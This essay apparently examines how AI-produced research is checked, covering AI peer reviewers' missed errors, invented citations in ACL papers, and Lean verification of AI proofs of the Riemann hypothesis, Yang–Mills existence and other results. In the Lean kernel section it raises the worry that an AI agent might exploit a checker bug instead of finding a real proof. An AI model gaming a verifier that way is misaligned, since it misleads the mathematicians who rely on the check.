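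AI reviewers also lack a specialist's sense of what matters. One complained that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and that nobody in the field expects authors to publish it, though a sceptic might side with the AI reviewer. In other cases, AI reviewers complained that something was missing when it was in the paper.

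Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many they find. Biswas and colleagues did this 783 times. A language model given a single instruction found 43 per cent of the errors, and the full AAAI system found 64 per cent. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one serious flaw in each of 200 articles from leading journals, and the four AI models tested found between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of them. Neither study tested human reviewers on the same altered papers, so it is hard to say whether they would have done better, but even the best AI reviewers missed more than a third of the errors.

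Hamroun also asked the models to review the original articles, and 75.6 per cent of the reviews called for major revision or rejection. These verdicts could be right, since a good journal can publish a flawed paper. But the outcome depended heavily on the choice of model, as one gave this verdict to 17.5 per cent of the articles and another gave it to all of them. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that AI reviewers can also be too generous if a paper is presented in the right way.

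King and Worthington cite two recent studies that compared human and AI reviews of journal manuscripts and got conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. For now, the safest way to use AI reviewers is probably to add them to human reviewers, as AAAI did, preferably with access to the code.

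### Invented references

Some faults that reviewers miss are visible in the paper itself. While preparing the proceedings of its 2026 conference, ACL discovered that over 100 papers it had accepted cited publications that do not exist. Software flagged the suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed each case by hand. ACL rejected the papers and later decided that their authors would have to resubmit them in the normal way. Reviewers had earlier caught the same fault in many other papers, but they did not catch it reliably.

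Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, but the true numbers may be higher because they looked up only the references that their software could not match. About two thirds of these papers had only one or two suspicious references, and a typical paper in the field has 39. A reviewer would have to know the literature very well or look up every reference to notice the invented ones.

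Whether a cited publication exists is about the easiest thing in a paper to check. If more than 100 papers can pass review with invented references, reviewers are unlikely to be catching most of the faults hidden in code. An invented reference does not prove that AI wrote the paper, since Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. It also does not show that the results are wrong, and a reviewer with limited time may reasonably concentrate on the experiments.

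### What a passed review is worth

How much it means for a paper to pass review also depends on which papers reach the reviewers. Ma points out that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many bad papers from being submitted. AI removes most of that effort, which is the problem arXiv's monthly limit is meant to address.

Suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 papers, of which 50 deserve to be accepted, and that a committee makes mistakes at the rates in the NeurIPS experiment. The committee would accept 48 per cent of the good papers, or 24, and 17 per cent of the others, or about 162. Only 13 per cent of the accepted papers would be good. At the conference, where the committees accepted about a quarter of the papers, that share was about half. The share in this example would be higher if most of the bad papers were obviously bad, because many of the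 papers NeurIPS rejected were borderline, and lower if the bad papers were well written and their faults were in the code.

Acceptance suggests that a paper is readable, fits the venue and makes a claim that specialists find plausible and interesting. A few years ago, no AI system could reliably write such a paper. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the experiment was done as described. Before other researchers build on an AI-written paper, they need to know how many papers the system produced for each one submitted, and someone other than the system's developers should have run the code.

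## How mathematicians accept AI proofs

A reader can check a written proof without repeating an experiment, because the argument itself is the evidence. The reviewers of The AI Scientist's paper, by contrast, could not see that its code had tested the wrong thing. A computer program can also check a proof if somebody writes it out in enough detail. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures faster than mathematicians could read the proofs, and checks by these programs became the main reason to believe the results.

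### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "if A, then B". As Nesterov points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), mathematicians adopted this definition but do not follow it strictly in their papers. They leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof checker is a program that requires every step.

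The checker behind the main AI proofs of 2026 is called Lean. Suppose a mathematician wants Lean to confirm that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first task is to write the claim in Lean's formal language, where an even number is one that equals some whole number added to itself. In ordinary symbols, the claim is

if a = k + k for some k, and b = l + l for some l, then a + b = m + m for some m

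The mathematician then has to supply a suitable m. Choosing m = k + l leaves one equation to prove:

(k + k) + (l + l) = (k + l) + (k + l)

This follows from the rules for reordering and regrouping a sum, which Lean's users have already proved and stored in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean expands the mathematician's short instructions into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. A single invalid step makes the proof fail. The kernel has no information about who wrote the proof, so the same file gets the same result whether it comes from a student or a professor.

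The result then depends on the kernel being correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several other checkers, in the hope that no two programs have the same bug. This worked well for years. In 2026, however, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and several bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. People also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

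Even a perfect kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. If the mathematician had left out the last "+ m" above, the conclusion would have been that a + b equals some number m, which is true of any two numbers, and Lean would have accepted the proof. The kernel also does not check whose ideas the proof uses or whether anybody understands it.

### The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

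Mathematicians faced proofs too long to check by hand well before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Their proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept an argument that nobody could read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof that a proof checker had verified from beginning to end.

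The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied partly on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees studied it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability".

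The four colour theorem was formally checked 29 years after its original proof, and the Kepler conjecture 16 years after. Formalising a major theorem was slow and usually took a team of volunteers, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. Few theorems in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, were in Lean. The post's author suspects this is because the field has a very large "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Within a month of the post's publication on 9 September 2026, one of the field's best-known conjectures had a proof in Lean.

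### OpenAI's October release and the Unique Games Conjecture

In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about problems that computers can solve only approximately in a reasonable time, such as dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

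OpenAI published a Lean version with the paper, so the machine check was ready before most experts had heard of the proof. People took longer to understand it. Scott Aaronson's blog post "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. Another commentator, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), complained that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. The commentator said a colleague had got a better version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to rewrite it, and wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

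Around 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses such code in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He thinks that Lean code provides important evidence, but that when AI has written it, people first need to check that the formal statement matches the theorem, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that it does not exploit a bug in the checker. On 12 November, five weeks after the release, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers.

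Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

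OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which is some evidence that the code is useful, but three cases are too few to compare the error rates of papers with and without it.

### One day to check the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some trivial cases, the function equals zero only when the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

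On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Claimed proofs appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, with no accompanying paper. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

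The next day the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through Buzzard's four tests:

| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
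| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including con-leche |

The first answer explains much of the speed. In July 2025, David Loeffler and Michael Stoll published *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which describes their work on Mathlib's account of the zeta function, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge had to meet a target that other people had set in public more than a year earlier, much as DeepMind did in CASP, so nobody had to ask whether Anthropic had chosen a conveniently weak version of the problem.

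Others checked the proof separately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the argument, records that two independent kernels accepted the whole proof on the day it was released. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

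Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company whose model had found the proof. Claude Code only ran ordinary checking programs, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could rerun them. Using it would have been a serious weakness if the checks had relied on Claude's opinion of the argument.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. The archive also contains a proof of the same property for the related Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Rubinstein's checks cover both results.

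On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in the ordinary way by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. The draft was far easier to read than Alpöge's code but much harder to certify. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours.

### Five experts on quantum Yang–Mills theory

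A computer had also checked OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, but five experts spent weeks examining it before they accepted it. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used it for about half a century, but until OpenAI's proof nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in the four dimensions of space and time. This is half of another famous problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

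OpenAI recruited the experts itself. In its announcement of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company says it asked outside researchers to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the new results. The group for this result was chaired by David Gross, a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe. Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem.

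In a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the informal version of the argument. They did not spend their time looking for gaps in the logic.

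By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

The Yang–Mills case differs from the Riemann hypothesis mainly in where the formal statement came from. Number theorists had agreed on a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof. For Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI supplied both the proof and the formal statement it was meant to prove, so somebody else had to decide whether the statement was good enough. In the committee's view, the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Lean cannot check this, and few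 people know enough physics and mathematics to try.

OpenAI had approached the experts, but they publicly criticised both its test and its treatment of earlier authors, which suggests they were independent.

Their decision to keep OpenAI's material private while studying it was more controversial. The committee argued that a short hold lets a result appear together with an account of what it does and does not establish, and compared this with arXiv, whose moderators hold papers for a few days. But it conceded that a group should not set such a policy for itself. It will release material as it arrives until physicists have discussed the matter openly. On 25 November it published everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, along with the problems it already knew of. A lot was left to assess because, as KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* indicates, the existence of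 Yang–Mills theory was only a subproblem of OpenAI's larger claims about the Standard Model of particle physics.

The Riemann case supports releasing code early. Dozens of people could compile Alpöge's code within a day because he had made it public. Delaying release makes more sense when the formal statement is new and outsiders could easily misread what the code proves, but even then the delay prevents other experts from helping.

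### The 3SUM result and its human authors

Anthropic handled a result in computer science more traditionally. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take roughly n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. For the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, they had also assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 3. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

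An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and published it on 5 October 2026 as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting the method's overheads. The proof's importance is theoretical, because results that depended on the assumptions have lost their support.

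Other researchers could treat this paper much like any other because its authors understood the argument, had improved it and could answer questions about it. Vassilevska Williams is also a leading figure in the area that relied on the two assumptions, so she had little reason to welcome their failure. In a note about the paper, she makes clear that the model produced the original proof.

### The recommendations of 29 September 2026

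A week before OpenAI's October release, a group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had given no details, and the group had asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such work. More than 600 replied, and "a clear plurality" of them, which may be less than a majority, supported the paper's recommendations.

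They distinguish papers that somebody understands from papers that nobody does. A mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual rules: post a preprint, send the paper to a journal and give talks about it. The 3SUM paper seems to fit this description.

For proofs that nobody yet understands, the recommendations ask more of the laboratory:

- It should search the literature and cite the papers that introduced the ideas, even if its model found them independently.
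- It should use its models to rewrite each proof in the style of a normal mathematical paper.
- It should formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly how much of each paper a checker has verified.
- It should publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It should explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.
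- It should deposit the results in scholarly repositories that no AI laboratory controls, and should not use them as marketing.

The request for failed attempts matters because the Lean check doesn't show how often a model fails. Leaving out the failures doesn't weaken the evidence for the theorem, since a correct proof is correct however many failures preceded it. But anyone who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics needs the failures too, just as readers of The AI Scientist's three papers needed to know about the other 34 manuscripts.

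The recommendations also ask laboratories to pay for the work of understanding their proofs, without directing it. Existing non-profit institutions would decide who gets the money. This would keep a laboratory from choosing which of its results mathematicians study, or from paying only those likely to praise them. The group would prefer laboratories not to test advanced problems on private models at all, and asks them to stop. (It was not the first appeal of this kind. The Washington Post reports that more than 2,300 people had signed the Leiden Declaration, which calls for ethical and transparent uses of AI in mathematics.)

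The October release met these requests only in part. OpenAI formalised many of the results, but it put the papers in its own online repository, and most of them were hard to read, according to the complaint that theHigherGeometer quotes. OpenAI came closer to a reply in its announcement of 26 October, where it said its release process "continues to evolve in response to feedback". It let the shepherds advise on how to release each of the three new results. It also described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that others would have to turn into scientific understanding.

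That description is accurate about the state of the papers, but the company leaves most of the work to outsiders. The description is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, which presents the same manuscripts as "three new discoveries". A laboratory that wants credit for a discovery can reasonably be expected to find out who had the earlier ideas.

### Whether a checked proof needs anyone's endorsement

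Someone could object that all these committees and recommendations are unnecessary. Hilbert defined a proof as a list of steps that follow the rules. If Lean confirms that they do, the theorem is true, and a professor's approval adds nothing. Human referees are also less reliable than Lean, since twelve of them could not get beyond 99 per cent certainty on the Kepler conjecture. A mathematician who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof only needs to know that it is true.

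Nesterov's comparison with software gives this view some support. Anyone can train a neural network that plays chess better than a grandmaster, but nobody can look at its numbers and explain why it plays so well. People judge such programs by whether they work, and they could come to judge proofs by whether they pass the checker.

The reception of the Riemann proof suggests that many mathematicians already accept AI proofs as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof without claiming to understand its argument. According to press reports collected in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code himself and called it "an historic moment", but added that much work remained to understand the details.

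But the objection holds only if somebody has already settled what the theorem says. Experts had done this for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof appeared, so their work was easy to overlook. For Yang–Mills theory, they still had to work out the statement, and the first version was too weak. Competent people therefore still need to vouch for the statement of a checked proof, even though nobody needs to vouch for its logic.

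Their work may become harder to do well. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in formal proof respond to calls to use AI to formalise the whole subject as quickly as possible. They like the goal but think a rushed attempt would probably do "lasting damage". One danger is that if a library contains a badly chosen definition, every theorem that uses it may mean something slightly different from what readers think, and the kernel will still accept them all.

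AI laboratories have asked mathematicians to assess their results rather than rely on machine checks alone. When an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026, the company solicited commentary from mathematicians. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. In August, Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function, which came from an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings. Two of the company's own mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined them while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Lean could confirm that the theorem was true, but the company still wanted people to explain how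 it related to earlier work and why it mattered.

### Making AI proofs shorter

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the ideas in a proof may solve other problems. Aaronson, who expected the Riemann proof to be correct, wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that extracting the proof's ideas would take years.

The work began immediately. Rubinstein finished a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of three AI systems. The longer guide is far from a complete proof. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims stated in classical terms, proves none of them outright, and indicates what it takes from the Lean code. A shortened version of the formal proof followed on 25 November.

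Progress has been much faster on another theorem from OpenAI's October release. It concerns Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical real zeros of L-functions very close to 1. If they existed, primes would behave strangely. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Konstantin Kakaes reported in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in November that mathematicians spent the weeks after the release posting simpler and simpler versions of OpenAI's proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford produced one that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the argument to three pages.

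Green found his version in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Barreto and others used AI models to simplify it further. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally avoids reading AI papers directly. He asks an AI model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. In this case, AI systems did some of the explaining that a human spokesperson would normally do. Mathematicians could trust the explanation because they ended up with a proof short enough to check themselves.

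A three-page proof is also easier to accept fully, because number theorists can teach it, adapt it and identify its key step. OpenAI's original paper had already proved the theorem, but people and AI models took several weeks to turn the proof into one that others could comfortably use.

### Credit and the Clay prize

Disputes over credit have lasted longer than disputes over correctness. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 AI agents that found the proof, and a formal check in Lean gave others confidence that it was correct.

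The argument was about how OpenAI came to work on the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took it up after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reports. Deciding who was right would take evidence about who knew what and when, such as messages, drafts and the prompts given to the agents, which rerunning the Lean code could not provide. The September recommendations ask laboratories to publish some of this evidence.

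In the Yang–Mills case, the same five people accepted the theorem but faulted the credit. They checked the theorem with a computer and their own formal tests, but to assess the credit they had to know the literature and judge how much the new construction owed to it. The evidence from these cases fairly consistently shows that once people agree on what a theorem says, Lean can settle whether the proof is correct, often within a day. Credit still depends on testimony, knowledge of earlier work and the judgement of other mathematicians.

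Dividing the credit between a mathematician and an AI can be hard, even when the mathematician cooperates. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and says that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each, according to Kakaes, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Nobody else can say exactly how much he and Claude each contributed without seeing the record of that work.

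The Clay Mathematics Institute will have to consider both correctness and credit. In 2000 it offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, the behaviour of the Navier–Stokes equations, and the existence of Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Riemann proof still lacked a definitive written exposition and recognition from the institute.

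Verification in Lean alone will not be enough to win the prize. Under the institute's rules, revised in 2018, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Alpöge's proof has met the standard for correctness, but the institute would still have to decide whether a Lean archive counts as a publication, since the two-year wait starts only once the proof is published.
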